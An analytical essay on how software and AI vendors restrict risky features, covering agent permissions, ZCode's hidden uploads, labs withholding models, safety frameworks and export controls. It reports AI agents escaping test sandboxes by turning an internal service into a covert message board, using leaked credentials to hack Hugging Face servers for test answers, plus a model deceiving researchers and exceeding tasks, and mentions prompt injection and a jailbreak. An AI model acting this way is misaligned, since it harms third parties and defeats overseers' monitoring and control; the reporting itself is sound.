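An operating system can enforce limits on an agent regardless of what the agent's maker decides. When Anthropic replaced Claude Code's permission prompts with automated review, macOS kept showing its own permission prompts for protected folders. Agent makers also have less bargaining power with operating system makers than a popular website would, since few people will replace a computer because an agent has to ask for access. Browser makers used similar leverage to remove plugins that other companies still wanted to offer.

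The strongest example is the iPhone, where no setting lets another company's agent read iMessage conversations. Users therefore can't lift the limit, even if they are impatient or an agent persuades them to try. A regulator could, however. Gruber reports that the European Union wants to use its Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in digital services, to make Apple allow this kind of access.

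Platform limits protect some things much better than others. An operating system can keep an agent out of a folder, but once someone signs in to their email through an agent's browser, the operating system has no good way to distinguish a message they wanted to send from one caused by a planted instruction. Permissions can also spread from one program to another. Heer has given Full Disk Access to Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands, and a coding agent started from Terminal can use that access too.

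The platform owners also sell their own agents. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, writes that Apple's upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data that the company had walled off for years. According to Viticci, Siri can reach as much as an app with Full Disk Access but does not go through the same permission process or appear on the same list. Apple can reasonably argue that Mac users already trust it with their data, but that trust does not protect them from prompt injection. An instruction planted in an email could mislead Siri as well as Muse.

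Heer worries that Apple's restrictions on Full Disk Access could protect Siri, but does not believe that Apple intends this. An agent that needs a dozen clicks and a password will struggle to compete with one that is already installed. Feeley (2026), in *Apple Will Charge Rent to Every Agent*, cites a Bloomberg report that Apple is developing an autonomous agent and has considered releasing it as soon as the end of 2027. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents [Gurman]*, reports that Apple has also discussed an App Store for agents. If Apple took a share of their sales, as it does with apps, it would have a financial reason to keep agents out of some parts of its devices unless they came through the store.

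Microsoft can make money from restrictions more directly. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promotes Agent 365, which lets employers monitor and limit the agents on their computers, and a service that runs agents on separate machines in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft has a reason to maintain these controls because companies pay for them. Home users do not bring in that revenue, and Microsoft also wants people to run agents on Windows, so the limits on home users' agents seem more likely to weaken.

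These interests do not make the restrictions bad for users, and they may help the restrictions last, as they probably did with Flash on the iPhone. It is useful to check whether a company's own agent has to follow the same rules as other companies' agents. Microsoft's does in one respect, since Copilot Actions was off by default and must ask for access to the six folders. According to Viticci, Siri does not have to follow the rules that apply to other companies' agents.

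### Z.ai removes an upload feature

Some agents take data from files they are allowed to open, and folder permissions can't prevent this. On 18 September 2026, a user of ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese AI company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), reported that it was secretly uploading whole projects. According to *智谱ZCode上传用户仓库* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, the user found that ZCode sent the project and its complete history to a server whenever someone was signed in. That history could include old passwords and the names of unannounced features. The uploading was on by default, and the program had no setting to turn it off.

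Z.ai admitted it the same day. It said the uploads came from a code-indexing feature that produced a reference guide to the project, and that it deleted the data afterwards. The company apologised, reset customers' weekly usage allowance and promised to publish ZCode's source code.

TechNode reported the publication of ZCode's source code by Zhipu (Z.ai) on 21 September (*Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS*, 2026). The next day, Abdullahi confirmed that the company had disabled some ZCode features (*Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). By 24 September, the company said it had removed the code that could upload projects (TechNode, *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy*, 2026). The reversal took six days, whereas Microsoft took years to restrict macros.

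Z.ai had much less to lose than Microsoft. Few customers would miss a feature they had not known about, and programmers can easily switch to another coding tool. The people harmed were Z.ai's own customers, who could see from the user's evidence what had happened to their code. These conditions are much less common when an agent sends a fraudulent email to a stranger, or when customers depend on the risky feature every day.

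Outsiders can check the published code to see whether the current program still contains the upload feature, but the code doesn't show what Z.ai did with the projects it had already received. In *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, Stan (2026) cites the researcher who discovered the uploads as saying that the record of earlier changes is missing, so outsiders can't use it to find out when the uploads began.

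## Do AI companies hold back whole models when rivals do not?

OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld whole AI models several times in 2026, even though people would pay for such models and a rival may sell them an equivalent. Z.ai gave up less when it removed an upload feature that few customers wanted. Most of the holds on whole models lasted a few weeks, and the company usually had another strong model on sale. The longest hold of 2026 restricts only some of what a model can do.

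### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text convincingly, but withheld the full model. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It first published a small version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

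By then, similar models were already public. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce, a business software company, released a slightly larger model in September.

In November 2019, OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. That could mean that holding back the full model had worked or that it had been unnecessary. GPT-2 is also a poor test of commercial pressure, because OpenAI had no customers to lose until it started selling access to its models in 2020.

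### What the safety frameworks allow

Leading AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which set out when they will add safeguards, delay a release or stop training. The table shows whether a rival's behaviour can change what a company has to do under four of these frameworks.

| Company and version | How a rival's behaviour matters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
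| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The company's own adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | The strictest threshold covers only models that make a catastrophe possible in a way other tools do not, so a rival's release could take Meta's model below it |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company promises to delay its most powerful models only if it clearly leads or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards |

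OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The rival clause is an exception, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism when it appeared. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgment should let outsiders tell if OpenAI ever uses the clause.

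Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place, and to withdraw a model from use if nothing else could reduce the risk. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise these promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

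Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

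Anthropic still promises to delay models in two cases, both limited to models that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe better than it has.

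Neither promise covers the case where competition matters most, when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the trust that oversees it must both approve.

The clauses could also reinforce one another. If one developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI might have grounds to relax its requirements, and Anthropic would have no duty to delay. That would fit the argument that competition leads to a race, but so far the companies have held back more than one might expect from their written rules. Anthropic, for example, withheld its most capable model six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause.

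### How access to Anthropic's Mythos models widened

According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was concerned that Claude Mythos Preview would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own products, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
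|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, for a total of around 200 |
| By 10 June | The public, through a version with safeguards called Fable 5; a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5, without those safeguards |
| November | The public, through Fable 5.2; security teams and life scientists who pass Anthropic's checks could use Mythos 5.2 |

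Anthropic chose the organisations it added in June because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

With Fable 5, Anthropic replaced its hold on the whole model with a narrower restriction on certain uses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the current Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, except that Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The hold on the whole model lasted about nine weeks, while the narrower restriction, counted from April, has lasted almost eight months.

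Anthropic loses much less revenue by keeping the narrower restriction. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 to write software or analyse a spreadsheet may never notice it. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic can also charge the security teams and scientists who pass its checks. Similarly, Microsoft could make its block on macros permanent once it had found a way to exempt most ordinary office work.

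Hart reports that OpenAI planned a similar restriction, offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to trusted defenders at first. That reduced the pressure on Anthropic, because customers who failed Anthropic's checks could not simply buy the same thing from its main rival. The companies may have been following each other or may have independently reached the same view of the danger.

### When OpenAI paused and Anthropic appeared not to

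In August 2026, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while its main rival seemed to be proceeding as before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI added safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

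OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test in July. It held back some larger training runs until it had met new security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. OpenAI described its pauses on 18 August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

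But two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The two companies' pauses may therefore have overlapped, although outsiders thought only OpenAI had stopped.

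Rivals can see a new feature but not a postponed training run, which makes cooperation harder. A company that wants its competitors to slow down has to announce its own pause, and they have to believe it.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it announced the August slowdown. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, as with Mythos, the strongest cyber capabilities were kept for a small group of trusted testers.

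### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

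These faults left OpenAI with fewer options than Anthropic had with Mythos. A company worried about criminals misusing a model can sell it to vetted banks and security firms, but a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a risk to trustworthy customers too. OpenAI would also have borne more of the harm, since its customers would have been the first to suffer from an agent that ignored their instructions. If vendors protect people when they themselves suffer from their products' failures, a company should be readiest to withhold this kind of model.

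OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for an improved model. In the meantime, OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which was less than a month old when the company cancelled its successor.

While OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's published results showed the model ahead of GPT-6 Astra on several tests. On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes paid freelance projects as well as a professional would, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Some customers may have switched because of this lead, though Anthropic might have led even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 on time.

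### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so because, without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the latest model and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic's programs for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for the model. The company also limited its own employees' use of the model.

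The pause is due to last six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Fable 5.2 remains on sale, so Anthropic too has a recent model to offer in the meantime. Anthropic did not make its pause conditional on competitors pausing, but Johnson writes that Amodei does not intend for the company to pause alone while rivals overtake it, and that he hoped to nudge them towards a larger halt.

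Amodei (2026) also argues that restraint can bring commercial benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

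Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would make the practice seem more important to recruitment than it is. Amodei gives no figures for the revenue lost, so it is hard to tell how much commercial pressure these decisions withstood.

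### Holds that the US government imposed or requested

The US government forced Anthropic's most abrupt withdrawal of models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

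The government's stated concern was a jailbreak published two days earlier, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic examined it and found that it exposed only minor, known flaws. But the government had identified a real weakness. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past Fable's safeguards, the public would have much the same model.

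The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Mythos 5 also returned, but only for a set of US organisations.

OpenAI's experience that month falls between a voluntary hold and a compelled one. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI wrote that it was doing so "at their request" and planned a general release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival's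 models offline, and may not have felt free to refuse.

OpenAI wrote that such an arrangement should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The June order on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, while Anthropic's voluntary hold on Mythos Preview lasted about nine weeks, even though a company cannot end a compelled hold when sales suffer. One likely reason is that Fable 5 was already on sale, so the order took away something customers were using, whereas Mythos Preview had never been available to the public.

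### How long the holds lasted and what they cost

| Model | Who decided | Wait for general release | What the public could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (2019) | OpenAI | Almost nine months | Smaller versions, then other people's models of similar size |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic | About nine weeks, until Fable 5 | Claude Opus models |
| Mythos models' cyber capabilities (April 2026) | Anthropic | Still restricted after almost eight months | Weaker or safeguarded models |
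| Fable 5 (June 2026) | US government | 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 and rivals' models |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | OpenAI, at the government's request | About ten weeks at most, since the newer GPT-6 Astra was out in September | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | OpenAI | Under four weeks from the announced slowdown to the first release | OpenAI's earlier models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | GPT-6 Astra |
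| Anthropic's next models (November 2026) | Anthropic | At least six weeks planned | Fable 5.2 |

Neither company has published how many customers it lost during a hold. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which in August, seven weeks after Fable 5 returned, was on course for $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026). The June shutdown clearly did not cripple the business. But a company in such a fast-growing market can lose many customers and still report higher revenue, so the figure does not show that the hold did the business no harm.

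The losses from these holds were small, probably because customers always had another model from the same company and most holds ended before a large business could have tested a competitor's product and moved its work there. In late June, both companies were also under government limits, so neither could offer its newest model to the other's customers. These cases show that AI companies can hold back a model for weeks at little loss while they have another to sell. The record contains no case since 2019 of a company keeping its best model entirely off the market for a year while rivals sold an equivalent.

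### How long withholding can matter

A developer considering a longer hold must also account for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has published the parameters, it cannot take them back or force users to keep the safeguards. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

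If Epoch AI's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its cyber skills between early October and early November. After that, Anthropic's checks would still have kept people from using Mythos Preview for attacks, but a determined attacker could have downloaded the open-weight model instead. By the same estimate, a six-week pause uses up between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over open-weight models.

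The calculation is rough. The estimate describes a typical gap, and a model that was unusually far ahead would take longer to match. AISI compared open models with closed ones from several months earlier, so its comparison does not show that any open model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that open models had progressed so far that the question of who should get Mythos no longer mattered. There is good evidence that these models lack comparable protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, the maker of ZCode, refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

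But a restriction that lasts only six months can still prevent harm if people use the time. The Project Glasswing partners could look for flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool, and any flaw they fixed would stay fixed once the tool became common. Withholding a model is therefore more like giving defenders a head start than like Microsoft's block on macros, which the company intends to keep indefinitely.

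The value of the head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Epoch AI's researchers gave a later Z.ai model, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that finds a flaw with Mythos and publishes the fix before its customers receive it could therefore help an attacker who has only an open-weight model.

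## Which interventions made vendors change?

Vendors have taken from two days to more than ten years to restrict a feature after someone first abused it. The table compares the cases. "Abuse" includes demonstrations by researchers, and a restriction counts as effective if it protected most users without them having to do anything.

| Case | First known abuse | First effective restriction | Delay | Likely trigger | Did the vendor name it? | Loosened later? |
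|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros, first wave | 1995 | Office 2000 to Office 2007, in stages | 4 to 11 years | Macro viruses | Unclear | Yes, one-click override in Office 2010 |
| Office macros, second wave | Early 2014 | July 2022 | Over 8 years | Ransomware | Yes | Paused for weeks, then restored |
| Outlook attachments | March 1999 | June 2000 | Under 15 months | ILOVEYOU | Yes | Partly, through new overrides |
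| Windows web server | July 2001 | April 2003 | 21 months | Code Red and Nimda worms | Yes | No |
| Flash on the iPhone | None needed | June 2007, at launch | None | Apple's wider interests | In part | No |
| AutoRun on USB sticks | By April 2008 | February 2011 | Almost 3 years | Conficker | Yes | No |
| Java and other plugins in Chrome | By mid-2010 | 2014 to 2015, in stages | 4 to 5 years | Google's decision | Yes | No |
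| Flash on computers | By 2011 | 2016 to 2021, in stages | 5 to 10 years | HTML5 | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT plugins | May 2023 | November 2023 | 6 months | Researchers' demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Windows Recall | Around the start of June 2024 | 7 June 2024 | About a week | Public criticism | Yes, vaguely | Apparently not |
| Perplexity's Comet | August 2025 | October 2025 | 2 months | Brave's demonstration | Unclear | No sign of it |
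| Windows agents' access to folders | None known | December 2025 | Still in testing | Criticism | No | No sign of it |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 2 days | Government order | Yes | Lifted after 19 days |
| OpenAI's internal tests | May 2026 | From July 2026, effect uncertain | About 2 months | Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Too early to tell |
| ZCode uploads | By 18 September 2026 | By 24 September 2026 | 6 days | A user's evidence | Yes | No sign of it |
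| Full Disk Access on Macs | By early October 2026 | November 2026, in a test version | At least 6 weeks | Complaints about Muse | No | Too early to tell |

Office macros have two rows because the early defaults worked for some years, until Microsoft added the "Enable Content" button and attackers returned to using macros.

The AI products have much shorter delays than the older software, but the comparison is biased in their favor. The table includes only cases in which the vendor has already acted. If attackers first abused an agent feature in 2025 and its maker restricts it in 2035, nobody can list that ten-year delay yet. Several of the recent abuses were also demonstrations on new products, so the vendor could add a limit before many customers depended on the feature.

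A vendor's explanation is useful evidence because the vendor took part in the decision, but vendors also prefer to give reasons that make them look good. For Comet, ChatGPT's plugins and the Windows folder prompt, the evidence shows only that a restriction followed criticism or a demonstration.

### Public incidents and the Trustworthy Computing memo

ILOVEYOU is the best evidence that a damaging incident can force a restriction. Microsoft announced the Outlook block within two weeks of the outbreak. Melissa had exploited the same program 14 months earlier with much less effect, and Seltzer (2009) writes in *10 Years With Melissa, the Worm that Changed the World* that Melissa wasn't enough to make Microsoft change its permissive defaults. ILOVEYOU also led Microsoft to conclude that a stronger warning, the less drastic option, had failed.

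The Code Red and Nimda worms followed in 2001. They spread through Microsoft's web server software, which many customers were running without knowing it because Windows 2000 Server installed it by default. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU as the attacks that led to the memo.

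Gates also gave a commercial reason. According to eWeek's *Microsofts About-Face*, he argued in the memo that unless customers trusted the software, new features would not matter and the company's work on .NET, its new platform for online services, would be wasted. Microsoft was asking businesses to entrust more of their operations to its products just after worms had disrupted many companies. The worms therefore threatened Microsoft's future sales, even though it had not paid for most of the damage.

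Users' complaints alone had achieved less. Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quoted an analyst at the research firm IDC who was surprised that Microsoft was "only now" hearing demands its users had long been making loudly. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called the Trustworthy Computing programme Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the company's leadership.

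Gates had offered the Outlook update as a good example of the new approach, but The Register, which reprinted the memo, replied that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get that change. Schneier (2002), in *Results, Not Resolutions*, proposed judging Microsoft by what it did next.

Microsoft did commit a lot of staff time to the programme. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, citing The New York Times, records a plan for 7,000 programmers to stop development for all of February 2002 and take security training, which is about 580 person-years of work. The company later built its security checks into the Security Development Lifecycle, a standard process that every product team had to follow.

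Microsoft also changed some defaults. Windows Server 2003 installed the web server only if an administrator chose it, which closed the route Code Red had used into machines whose owners didn't need a web server. In 2004, a year after the Blaster worm, a large update to Windows XP turned on the firewall by default. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* reports that by the memo's tenth anniversary, experts inside and outside the company thought Windows had become harder to compromise.

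But the memo's general rule that security comes first did not settle what would happen to popular features, because product teams still had to decide how much inconvenience their customers would accept. Microsoft left AutoRun on for USB sticks in older versions of Windows until 2011, and in 2010 it made macros easier to enable. Many companies depended on macros, while few people missed the web server because they had never used it.

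### The Cyber Safety Review Board's report

Microsoft received a similar lesson two decades later, in the summer of 2023. Hackers linked to the Chinese government forged login credentials with a signing key stolen from the company and read mail in Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. They got into 22 organisations, according to Claims Journal (2024), and their targets included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports that they stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

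In a report published on 2 April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a White House panel set up to examine major cyberattacks, found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the board as basing these findings on a series of avoidable errors. The board also said Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management, and urged it to publish a reform plan.

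The board could not fine Microsoft or give it orders, but Microsoft responded within about a month. In May 2024 it expanded its Secure Future Initiative, said it was adopting the board's recommendations, and tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done in 2002.

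The Cyber Safety Review Board's report was only part of the reason Microsoft changed. Microsoft had launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months before the board published its findings. In January 2024 it disclosed another intrusion, by Russian hackers who read its executives' email. The US government was also one of its largest customers, so official criticism threatened its sales. The report most plausibly influenced the initiative's expansion in May 2024, because Microsoft cited it. How much security improved as a result is less clear. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

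### Windows Recall

On 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's message, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of computers. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and uses AI to make the pictures searchable. Someone who remembers seeing a blue sofa on a website last month can type "blue sofa" and find the page. The pictures stay on the computer, but they can include bank statements, private messages and anything else on the screen.

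Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default, with users able to opt out only after setting up their computers. Researchers found that early versions stored data unencrypted, and showed how malicious software could steal it. On 7 June, Microsoft reversed the default. Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that the company had heard "a clear signal" that it could make the choice easier and improve the safeguards, as quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Controversial Windows Recall Feature* (2024).

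Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* announced three changes. Recall would be off by default. Users would have to set up Windows Hello, which identifies them by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching. Windows would keep Recall's screenshots encrypted until they had done so. Six days later, Microsoft postponed the public preview.

In September 2024 Microsoft described a more thorough redesign of Recall. According to Windows Central, Recall would keep its data in an isolated part of the computer's memory and try to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users could uninstall it. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, told SecurityWeek that the company had never built anything this significant on the user's own machine.

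Microsoft eventually released Recall in April 2025, still off by default (ITPro, *Third time lucky?*), and that default has apparently held since. Simões (2026) reports in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* that Microsoft has also begun testing a different tool with a similar purpose that does not rely on constant monitoring.

*I Can't Recall a Win-Win Like This* argues that, apart from the delay, making Recall opt-in was the only meaningful concession. It was probably the most important one, since it protects everyone who never turns Recall on. But it doesn't protect people who do, so encryption and the check for the user's presence matter for them.

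Criticism probably caused the reversal, given how quickly Microsoft changed course and what Davuluri wrote. It is less clear which critics mattered. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* points to both a general outcry and technical findings published that week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was also about to testify to Congress about the review board's report, and the company postponed the preview on the day he testified. Microsoft cited its Secure Future Initiative in the announcement, but the initiative had not stopped it from planning the original default.

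Recall was also easy to restrict because nobody had bought a computer with it yet and no business had built a product on it. Criticism has been less effective at changing other defaults. *I Can't Recall a Win-Win Like This* says that Windows silently turns on OneDrive backup even after people have refused it several times.

### Large customers and platform owners

Large customers have mostly won controls that apply only to their own organizations. GitHub let them stop employees from skipping Copilot's permission prompts, and Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators six extra weeks before it changed Claude Code's default. Both measures suit large customers, but neither company has published the requests behind them, so we can only guess how much influence any particular customer had.

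The 2016 setting that let employers block macros from the internet is the best example of an optional control helping people beyond those who used it, because Microsoft learned from it before extending the block to everyone. In July 2022, Microsoft withdrew the new default for several weeks because of customer feedback. Software makers' concerns had also helped keep the AutoRun restriction optional for more than 17 months. Customers ask vendors to protect them and to keep their existing work running. Their requests about existing work tend to be more specific because they can identify what stopped working, such as a particular spreadsheet.

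Platform owners can restrict another company's product without its consent. Google's removal of plugins from Chrome is the strongest example, because Oracle could not keep Java running there and millions of people were still using the affected plugins. But browser makers exempted Flash for years because too many websites needed it. Platform owners still depend on their own users, who might change browsers if much of the web's video stopped working.

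### The Hugging Face break-in

Law can work faster than any of these pressures. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the US government ordered it to restrict access. But that order lasted only 19 days, and most legal action is much slower. The effect of a lawsuit can also be hard to separate from the effect of the incident behind it, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 hacking problems called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

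OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out:

1. In May, agents in training found that they could leave files in Artifactory for other agents to read, which turned it into a message board. They also found a flaw that made it fetch pages from the internet for them.
2. In early July, their activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed.
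3. By 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym problems had found new ways to do both.
4. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that people had accidentally left public. It shared them on the message board.
5. Over the following days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for answers to the test.

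About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented this. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the July crash did not know how significant these findings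 were.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its tests are a public nuisance, meaning they interfere with rights the whole community shares. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

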